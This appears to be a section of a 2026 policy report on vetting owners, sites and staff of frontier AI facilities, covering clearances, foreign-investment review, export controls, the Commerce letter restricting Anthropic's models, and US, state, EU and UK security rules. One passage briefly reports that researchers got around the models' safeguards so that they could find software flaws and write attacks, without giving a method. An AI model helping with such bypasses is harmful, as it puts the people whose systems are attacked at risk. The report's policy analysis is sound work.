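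## Who would count as a trusted operator, and how would owners, sites and staff be vetted?

An inspector who tests a facility's locks and software may not discover that its owner, a supplier or a technician works for a rival state. A government that wanted to rely on private companies would also have to vet the people and firms behind the facility. Here, a trusted operator means one that a government has vetted as fit to run a frontier AI facility and continues to inspect. No American law defines such an operator, but the United States does have rules for vetting defense contractors, foreign investors, data centers abroad and foreign staff. Each set of rules has its own purpose and misses part of what matters for AI.

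The government would also have to decide whom to vet. Several firms share control of a site like Abilene, so vetting only OpenAI would leave out the companies that control the doors and the servers.

### Clearing a company

The facility clearance is the most thorough American system for vetting a company. Despite its name, it is a finding that a company, not a building, may hold classified information. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for defense employers, officials base this finding on who owns and controls the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees the companies that hold an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts.

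A company needs a sponsor to get a clearance, because it can't apply on its own. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the sponsor must be a government office or an already cleared contractor that needs the company to see classified information. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to send its ownership and governance documents, and 45 days to request background investigations of its key managers and submit their fingerprints.

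DCSA then checks the company against a list of conditions. The company must be an American legal entity located in the United States, with a record of honest dealing and enough cleared employees to run a security program. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all be eligible for clearances. DCSA decides who else with power over the company needs one, which can include an investor who has no part in daily operations but can veto board decisions. Foreign control can disqualify the company unless it accepts safeguards.

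A cleared company needs separate approval to store classified material on its own premises. DCSA then reviews its security periodically. If the company breaks the rules, DCSA can bar it from new classified contracts or revoke its clearance.

The process is slow largely because companies struggle to explain who owns them. Jones reports that DCSA receives about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and, as of December 2025, returned 67 percent as incomplete. A common mistake is to send a chart of employees when DCSA wants a chart of parent companies. An AI campus with a joint venture, outside investors and several tenants would probably find its ownership even harder to explain. DCSA publishes no average processing time.

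The clearance has a more basic problem as a test for AI operators, because it depends on a need to see government secrets. The weights of a model a company trains for its own business are not normally classified, so a developer without classified work can't get a clearance even if it wants one. A developer with a clearance could use it for a small defense project and train its best model at a site that DCSA never inspects.

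The government could get around this by classifying frontier models, but the staffing rules for classified work would then apply. Federal regulations (eCFR) require contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. DCSA can make an exception for a non-citizen with rare skills that a contract urgently needs, but never for Top Secret information. If these rules covered all frontier research, they would exclude many of the people who now do it.

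### Foreign owners and lenders

The clearance rules treat a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to affect the company's management in ways that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* lists the factors officials consider, including the record of espionage against American targets, the size and source of the foreign stake, any ownership by a foreign government, and the sensitivity of the information.

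Foreign ownership doesn't necessarily rule out a clearance. The company can negotiate an agreement that limits what the foreign owner can do, and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the standard forms:

| The foreign owner's position | Usual agreement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to choose a director, such as a 10 percent stake | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies that it won't get classified information. |
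| The right to choose a director but not to control the company, such as some 25 percent stakes | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American with no previous ties to the company or the owner joins the board. |
| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority of board seats. The company may need special permission to see the most sensitive information. |
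| Control of the company | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans cast the owner's votes. The owner keeps a say only over major steps such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing. |

A foreign lender or customer can also influence a company without owning shares. The government may then ask the company to change a loan, rely less on foreign income, or put its classified work in a separate unit. Some ownership agreements leave the foreign owner a board seat, while others take away its votes. Under both kinds, a security committee of the board oversees compliance and meets with DCSA at least once a year.

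These rules would matter in AI because developers need so much capital. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, discussed below, notes that investors from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have used government wealth to buy into AI infrastructure. Suppose such a fund owned 25 percent of an American data center company and could choose a director. A security control agreement would keep that director away from classified information, but the director could still discuss construction plans, chip orders and customers unless the government had classified that information.

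An agreement written for AI would need to cover these business secrets too. Keeping a director away from model weights should be easy, since directors have no reason to handle them. Algorithmic insights are harder to withhold, because a board may need to discuss a promising training method before approving billions of dollars to use it.

The Defense Department has proposed extending FOCI reviews beyond classified work. Its May 2026 proposal would require contractors and subcontractors with unclassified contracts over $5 million to disclose their owners and foreign ties, according to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026). *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026) puts the number of affected companies at up to 37,740. The rule generally excludes commercial contracts, but it could cover an AI company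 that sells the department an unclassified service. It wouldn't cover a developer that does no business with the department.

Suppliers get the least attention in this system. A subcontractor needs a clearance if it will handle classified information, but a company that makes cooling pumps or network cables usually won't need one, even though its parts could contain a backdoor. Even a full ownership review of every manufacturer wouldn't reveal whether someone tampered with a shipment in transit, so an operator would also need hardware checks like those in the SL5 Standard.

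### Reviewing foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that could give foreigners control of an American business, as well as certain smaller investments and property deals. According to the Association of American Universities' *Security Controls Chart*, a 2018 law widened the committee's powers because of concern about investment structures that could give foreigners access to critical technologies.

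If the American company needs access to classified information, CFIUS and DCSA carry out separate reviews at the same time. DCSA asks the parties for a plan to limit foreign influence and, if they can't agree on one, can recommend a full CFIUS investigation. This gives the government a chance to stop a risky purchase before the buyer learns the company's secrets.

However, CFIUS examines transactions rather than security in general. An American company with no foreign investors may never come before it, even if it protects its models badly. When Microsoft took the next phase at Abilene instead of OpenAI and Oracle, one American tenant replaced others, so the change alone would not have given CFIUS a foreign investment to review. A government that wanted to approve every new operator of a frontier site would need a broader power.

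### Approving data centers abroad

American companies also build AI facilities in other countries, where the US government has less control over the owner, the staff and the site. Its influence there comes mainly from controlling the supply of American chips. An exporter may need a separate license for each shipment of advanced chips to such a site, and the Commerce Department can refuse it.

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, opened an existing program for trusted foreign buyers to data centers in specified countries (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). A data center that joined could receive approved items from American exporters without a new license each time. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau wanted to ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity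 at these sites while reducing paperwork.

An operator must first pass a review, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that it may have to give detailed information about its customers, technical safeguards and compliance procedures. The government of the host country must also promise to keep the technology safe. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments makes the decision and can later remove an operator from the list. An operator that expects to buy several generations of chips would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the committee.

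The Biden administration built on this program in January 2025 with its AI diffusion rule, which aimed to control the global spread of advanced AI. The rule limited how many chips could go to particular countries and put export controls on model weights. It also created a universal status for approved operators working in many countries and a national status for those working in one.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, an applicant for the national status had to own its advanced computing capacity, provide information about its business and go through an intensive review by several agencies. Companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could not apply. If the same ownership condition had applied at Abilene, the applicant would have been Oracle, which controlled the machines. The government might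 not have vetted OpenAI, which controlled the models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Companies no longer had to follow the rule, though sources describe its status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as gone, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says only that the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it.

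The administration has since relied more on separate arrangements. Also in May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In June 2026, Commerce turned to letters addressed to one company to govern access to particular American models. Such arrangements can be adapted to each country or company, but operators can't read them in advance to learn what they would need to do to be trusted.

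### The dispute over building overseas

Supporters of building abroad argue that the United States may not be able to add enough computing capacity at home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper in a series funded by Google's charitable arm, describes long waits for power and grid connections in some parts of the country. Some counties have stopped approving new data centers, and several states are considering the same. Other countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. Placing inference servers near foreign customers also speeds up responses.

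The shortage at home may be less severe than this suggests. Brookings also reports that the United States is among the fastest countries at getting power to new data centers, partly because developers build their own power plants beside them. The argument about response speed also doesn't apply to training, because a model in training has no customers waiting for answers.

Opponents worry about more than hacking. A host government can use its own laws to demand data or force a company to change how it operates, and firewalls don't protect against a lawful order to local staff. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on a campus, moving would be slow and expensive, which gives the host influence over the company and potentially over Washington. The Gulf strikes of 2026 showed that a site can also be within range of an enemy's drones, and that the host can't promise to stop them all.

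In August 2026, Brookings was still asking which models and tasks could go to which countries, and on what conditions. It did not conclude that companies should keep all frontier facilities at home.

The case for building abroad seems strongest for inference with models that are already public, because customers benefit from having it nearby and the weights lose their advantage within months. It is weakest for training and internal research, which can be done almost anywhere with enough power and put a company's newest weights and methods at the site. A government could therefore let operators run a model abroad some months after its release while keeping unreleased models at home. Foreign customers who wanted the newest model could use servers in the United States, with slightly slower answers.

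That would still leave copies of valuable weights abroad, and an approved operator might run a different model from the one the government expected. Even after vetting the site, the government would need continuing information about what ran there, and the host would have to allow inspections.

### Foreign staff under export law

Under American law, a company can also export technology without sending anything abroad. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India reads controlled chip designs in California, for example, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a license before it lets the engineer see them. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign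 persons.

Defense contractors, chip companies and universities have worked under this rule for decades. Many use a technology control plan, a written procedure that specifies who may see controlled material and how the organization enforces the limits. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists what the Commerce Department looks for in a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. A good plan keeps most employees away from controlled material, so only a few need a license.

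AI makes such a plan harder to write. In an ordinary company, the controlled material is in known files, and a log can show who opened them. A powerful internal model can produce controlled information that wasn't in any file, for instance while a researcher tests whether it can help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends that developers record what employees ask the model and what it answers. These records would help with investigations, but the company would have to guard them because they would contain dangerous answers and sensitive research ideas.

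Companies still need licenses in some cases. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the company has to keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Some nationals of partner countries can see certain technology without a license, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Separate rules for weapons technology are stricter, and the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to keep its Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests.

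### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His letter to the company required a license before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

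The government was apparently worried about hacking. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. People could then use the models to discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. That would have cut off American hospitals, banks and security teams that used the models, as well as any foreign spies. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

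The restrictions ended in two steps:

- On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that talks had brought "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the license requirement.
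- On June 30, he removed the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as covering deemed exports too.

The list of trusted partners came close to a government finding that particular organizations were fit to use a frontier model. Anthropic described the partners as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick named them in an annex to his letter, but the passages Axios reported didn't describe what Anthropic had promised or what the safeguards were, so another company seeking the same status would have learned little about how to qualify.

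Lawyers also doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. A person who uses a model over the internet receives answers without seeing the weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology. Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over some remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if it already had that power.

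Commerce could reasonably answer that distillation makes AI different, since a rival can train its own model on enough of another model's answers. But the law already deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. An employee who can copy the weights themselves is a much clearer case, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release.

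The letter was also very broad for its stated purpose. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but required a license for every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls only on these two models and could still try the same approach with another.

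The order was a poor way to manage insider risk because it shut out foreign researchers whom Anthropic may have trusted for years, but would not have stopped an American employee who had taken a bribe.

### Matching the checks to the job

Just Security proposes to vet employees according to the damage they could do. Most would get a basic check, and only a few would go through something like a government security clearance:

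| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work without access to sensitive models | Check immigration status and government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking | Also review regular travel, business ties and other continuing contacts with countries of concern |
| Move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards | Apply clearance-style standards, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks for foreign influence, money problems and similar risks |

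The review of foreign contacts comes from the rules for weapons technology, which allow some transfers to foreign employees if the company has screened them for substantive ties to certain countries. Under this approach, a pattern of undisclosed payments from a Chinese company might disqualify an employee of any nationality, but a Chinese passport alone would not.

Deep checks on every employee would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom works for a foreign state, and that a deep check flags 90 percent of agents and 5 percent of innocent people. The company would probably catch the agent, but it would also flag about 50 innocent employees. If it checked only the 50 people who could move the weights, it would flag two or three innocent people, few enough to investigate properly.

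The narrower check works only if the company also prevents the other 950 employees from reaching the weights. It protects algorithmic insights less well, since many researchers in less sensitive jobs know valuable methods. A watch list would catch few of them if they decided to sell what they knew.

Linwei Ding's case at Google suggests that staff checks need to continue after hiring. He had worked there for about three years before he began copying files, so a check before he was hired could not have found his later ties to a Chinese start-up. Regular reviews of his travel and outside work might have found them. But he took files about chips rather than models, so a plan that reserved repeated checks for people with access to model weights might have missed him.

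### How much AI research depends on foreigners

Stricter exclusion would hurt American AI research because foreign researchers do much of the work. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at the authors of papers at top AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024. China was where 38 percent of them had earned their first degree, up from 29 percent five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72 percent of the researchers educated in China were now working at American institutions.

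These figures don't show how many employees a ban on foreign staff would remove. The 70 percent includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, none of whom are foreign persons under export law. The MacroPolo figures describe conference authors rather than employees of frontier developers, who publish much less than they used to. AI companies don't release their own numbers. But even if only a third of the 70 percent were foreign persons, a ban would remove almost a quarter of the country's leading researchers.

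Insiders are also a danger. RAND's experts thought bribing staff would probably help a routine state operation get closer to a model's weights. A foreign government can also threaten an employee's relatives at home, so it is fair to look more closely at some people with family in a hostile country. But bribery works on citizens as well, and an intelligence service would recruit Americans if it knew a company hired no one else.

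Excluding foreign researchers could also help a rival directly. Researchers who lose their jobs take what they know with them, and China has programs to recruit them. By hiring them, China would get that knowledge without espionage, and would also gain their future work.

The graduated approach therefore looks better than a ban, as long as the strict checks cover everyone with dangerous access, including citizens. However, no one has published a test of how many insiders it would catch. The Information reported that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. Companies can't yet be sure that the government will let them choose between the two approaches.

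### The conflict with California law

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where employment law makes some of these checks difficult. When an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to explain the inquiry in writing, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

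These rules protect people from losing a job because of a false report they never see, but they also alert a real spy to the employer's suspicions. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

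The federal government could do the sensitive part of staff vetting itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 mentions help with vetting as one way to support AI companies. Officials could check a candidate against intelligence records and give the company only a recommendation. The clearance system already limits how employers use vetting information, since a contractor may read an employee's security questionnaire to make sure it is complete but may not use the answers for anything else. Government checks would also draw on information that no private investigator could obtain.

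Just Security proposes instead that Congress override the procedural parts of the state law for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Both solutions would weaken a safeguard against mistakes. A researcher who shared a name with a suspect, or had an innocent relative in a foreign ministry, might lose access without learning why. An appeal to an official who could see the full file would reduce this risk without revealing sources to the employee. It would also give the government some idea of how often its recommendations were wrong.

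### A cleared company can still be hacked

Cleared contractors still have security lapses after vetting. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA documented 815 security violations that could have exposed classified information, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). DCSA also counted 1,032 unresolved weaknesses in September 2025. Most of the violations were self-reported and involved classified information that had ended up on an unclassified system. The numbers therefore partly reflect companies' honesty in reporting, and they don't measure how often foreign spies exploited the lapses.

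DCSA can't inspect facilities as often as it should. It had 479 industrial security staff in 2025 and oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Jones reports that DCSA assessed about 49 percent of the facilities that needed it that year. Officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for every year a review is late.

Over 99 percent of the companies that DCSA rated in 2025 were satisfactory or better, according to Jones. The ratings measure how well a company follows the rules for protecting classified information, so a good rating doesn't mean that the company has withstood an attack by state hackers.

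A government would have far fewer frontier AI operators to watch, so it could visit them much more often. But even a perfect investigation of owners and staff would have missed the main weaknesses behind several of the intrusions described earlier. Vetting would not have fixed the software flaw that helped hackers read email hosted by Microsoft, and hackers can still use a password stolen from an administrator who has passed every background check.

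## What have governments required of operators so far?

By December 2026, the US government had set no general security standard that a private company must meet before it trains or runs a frontier model. The White House's main measures of 2026 are voluntary, and most concern the release of models, not the protection of the buildings and networks that hold them. The binding duties to protect model weights come from California and the European Union, with New York and Illinois to follow in January 2027. The Defense Department must also write security rules for its AI suppliers.

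### The executive order of June 2

In response to AI models that are good at hacking, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of this ability, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold.

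The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

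The order states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president probably could not have created one by order alone. Just Security notes that he would have needed either an existing law to base it on, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one from Congress.

The order requires almost nothing of the facilities where models are kept. Its cybersecurity and insider-risk conditions apply to the government's access to a model during the review, not to the developer's own data centers. A developer could complete the review process while keeping another copy of the weights on a poorly defended server.

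Other parts of the order may help operators indirectly. They set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They also direct the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though this is unlikely to deter foreign intelligence officers who stay in their own countries.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It also notes that the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

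### The unpublished framework and "de facto licensing"

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that the public didn't know, including which models the framework covers. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that some companies got a preview, but developers of open-source models were largely left out.

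Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that a company is legally free to release a model but in practice waits for the government's approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, bases this claim on a sequence of events. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

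The Foundation for American Innovation has very different politics from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, but reached the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order actually created a mandatory system of pre-release approval, and that the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI proved it.

OpenAI's launch is the best evidence for this view because the company said it delayed the launch at the government's request. It doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. But Emil Michael, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. A company that has heard this threat and watched Anthropic switch off two models can't treat such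 a request as optional, even if its lawyers doubt the government has the power to carry it out.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on companies, although the arrangement lacks most features of an ordinary license. A nuclear operator can read the conditions for a license, apply for one and challenge a refusal. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that the government can suspend an AI developer's main product under criteria the public has never seen.

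The secrecy also makes the framework nearly useless as a security standard, because contractors and chipmakers can't design buildings and chips to meet requirements they aren't allowed to read. The order called for a framework about testing and sharing models, and the government has not said that the finished version covers data centers.

### Help for companies that want it

A second document from June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers facility security more fully. It gave the Defense and Energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

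The memorandum lists several kinds of help that agencies may offer:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which friendly experts attack a company's systems
- assistance with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't carry out alone
- better physical security and cybersecurity for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

These would address some of the weaknesses that a private operator can't fix alone. But the memorandum doesn't entitle any company to this help or require a minimum level of security in return, so the developers with the weakest defenses can decline to take part.

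The memorandum's binding instructions are for agencies, which must include security measures in the AI systems they adopt. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

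Under this rule, a developer that found someone had tampered with a model in military use might need the government's permission before switching it off. The rule protects the armed forces from losing a system in wartime, but the government would need an emergency procedure for granting that permission quickly.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board review the findings.

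The monitoring mainly covers what a model might do, such as help someone make a chemical weapon or hack into a system without permission. The subjects that National Law Review lists do not include preventing theft of the model. Some controls could serve both purposes, since a network that stops a model from reaching the internet also makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, names no agency to supervise the companies, and sets no penalties. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

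| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold the first board committee review |

Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for these audits. Until such standards exist, two auditors could give the same company different results, and an auditor could examine only what the company does well.

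A bigger limitation for facility security is that several companies that build or run the facilities did not sign the accord. OpenAI signed, but Oracle, which controls the servers at Abilene, and Crusoe, which built the campus there, did not. Microsoft and Amazon, which host models for other developers, did not sign either. The accord may work better at sites that a signatory owns and runs for itself.

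A company that breaks a promise could still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC might treat that as deception. It would have a harder case against a company that kept its promises but had made none about theft.

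The government may add to these rules in 2027. On October 4, Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" that will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the beginning of February.

### Rules for defense suppliers

The U.S. Congress has gone further with companies that sell AI to the military. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense policy law, requires the Defense Department to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of AI and make it binding on contractors. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, calls this "an important first".

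The section suits frontier AI in three ways. It applies to every company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department, so it could apply to cloud providers as well as developers. It covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods behind a model. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for work such as intelligence and military command.

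The section also directs the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. It contains no formula for doing this, so the department could use the section to justify either strict or lenient rules.

The law covers an AI system the department acquires, "and all associated components". If the military buys a model that a developer also sells to the public, the department could argue that the rules apply to its weights wherever the developer keeps them. A narrower reading would cover only the copy the military uses. Under either reading, the law would probably exempt an unreleased model that the department never buys, even though a rival state may want that model most.

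These duties may not apply to contractors for some time. Congress required a progress report within 180 days of the law's enactment on December 18, 2025 (by June 16, 2026), but set no deadline for the framework itself. Once the framework is finished, the department must change its procurement rules before the requirements become part of contracts.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a cybersecurity policy for the department's own AI systems. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-states.

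The 2027 defense law could add a duty to report incidents. A House subcommittee's draft, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate Senate bill, available from GovInfo, counts the theft of model weights as a covered incident for contractors that supply frontier models to the department.

Neither had become law when Congress returned after the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defense bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that legislators were still negotiating the final text.

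### What the states demand

California was the first state to pass a broad law on frontier AI safety. The law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

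This makes a company's security promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise, so a developer could comply by describing modest protections and keeping to them. The law does not require an independent security audit, though developers must explain how they use outside experts to assess risks. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for the law's main duties.

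Many thefts would fall outside the law's reporting rule. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But unauthorized access to model weights, or theft of them, counts only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign agency that copied a model and used it for espionage might never trigger a report. OpenAI's 2023 breach, in which a hacker read an internal forum, would not have triggered one either.

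New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but has some stricter terms. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York left out a requirement for yearly independent audits.

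Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on the same day. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, it requires covered developers to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorized access to model weights. This duty is more direct than California's because developers must have safeguards, not just describe them. A court or regulator would still have to decide how strong the safeguards must be.

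All three laws apply to developers, so a company that owns only the building or the servers has no direct duty under them and would have to take on the work by contract. The White House has issued executive orders aimed at halting state regulation of AI (National Law Review, 2026), though an executive order can't repeal a state law.

A federal reporting law might catch some incidents that the states miss. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 leaves CISA to define by regulation which companies must report serious attacks to it within 72 hours. Congress wrote the law with services such as power and water in mind, not model weights.

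### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union imposes the strictest general duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If the rule applied to a model at Abilene, OpenAI would be responsible for the security of a building and servers that belong to other firms, and would need contracts that let it check them.

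The duty began on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the European market by then. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law is less clear about a model that a company uses only internally and never offers in Europe.

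"Adequate" is vague, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that gives more detail. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the law. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects.

The code also lists measures for reaching the goal. A company should keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt stored copies, limit who can enter its data centers, and screen staff who have access. It can use other measures if they achieve the same result. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

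The code is much better than California's law at getting thefts reported. A signatory must report a serious security breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt.

The companies that run the buildings have separate duties in the EU under the NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law that covers large cloud and data center companies. They must manage security risks and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The directive aims to keep important services running and has no special rules for AI models.

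Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes a similar approach. As introduced in November 2025, it would treat data centers as essential services if they have a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. Operators would have to take proportionate security measures, report a serious incident within 24 hours, and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. The largest fines would be £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Every frontier AI facility in the country would be large enough to be covered, but the duties depend on the site's size, not the value of the models inside, so a campus training a frontier model could face the same rules as one that stores company email.

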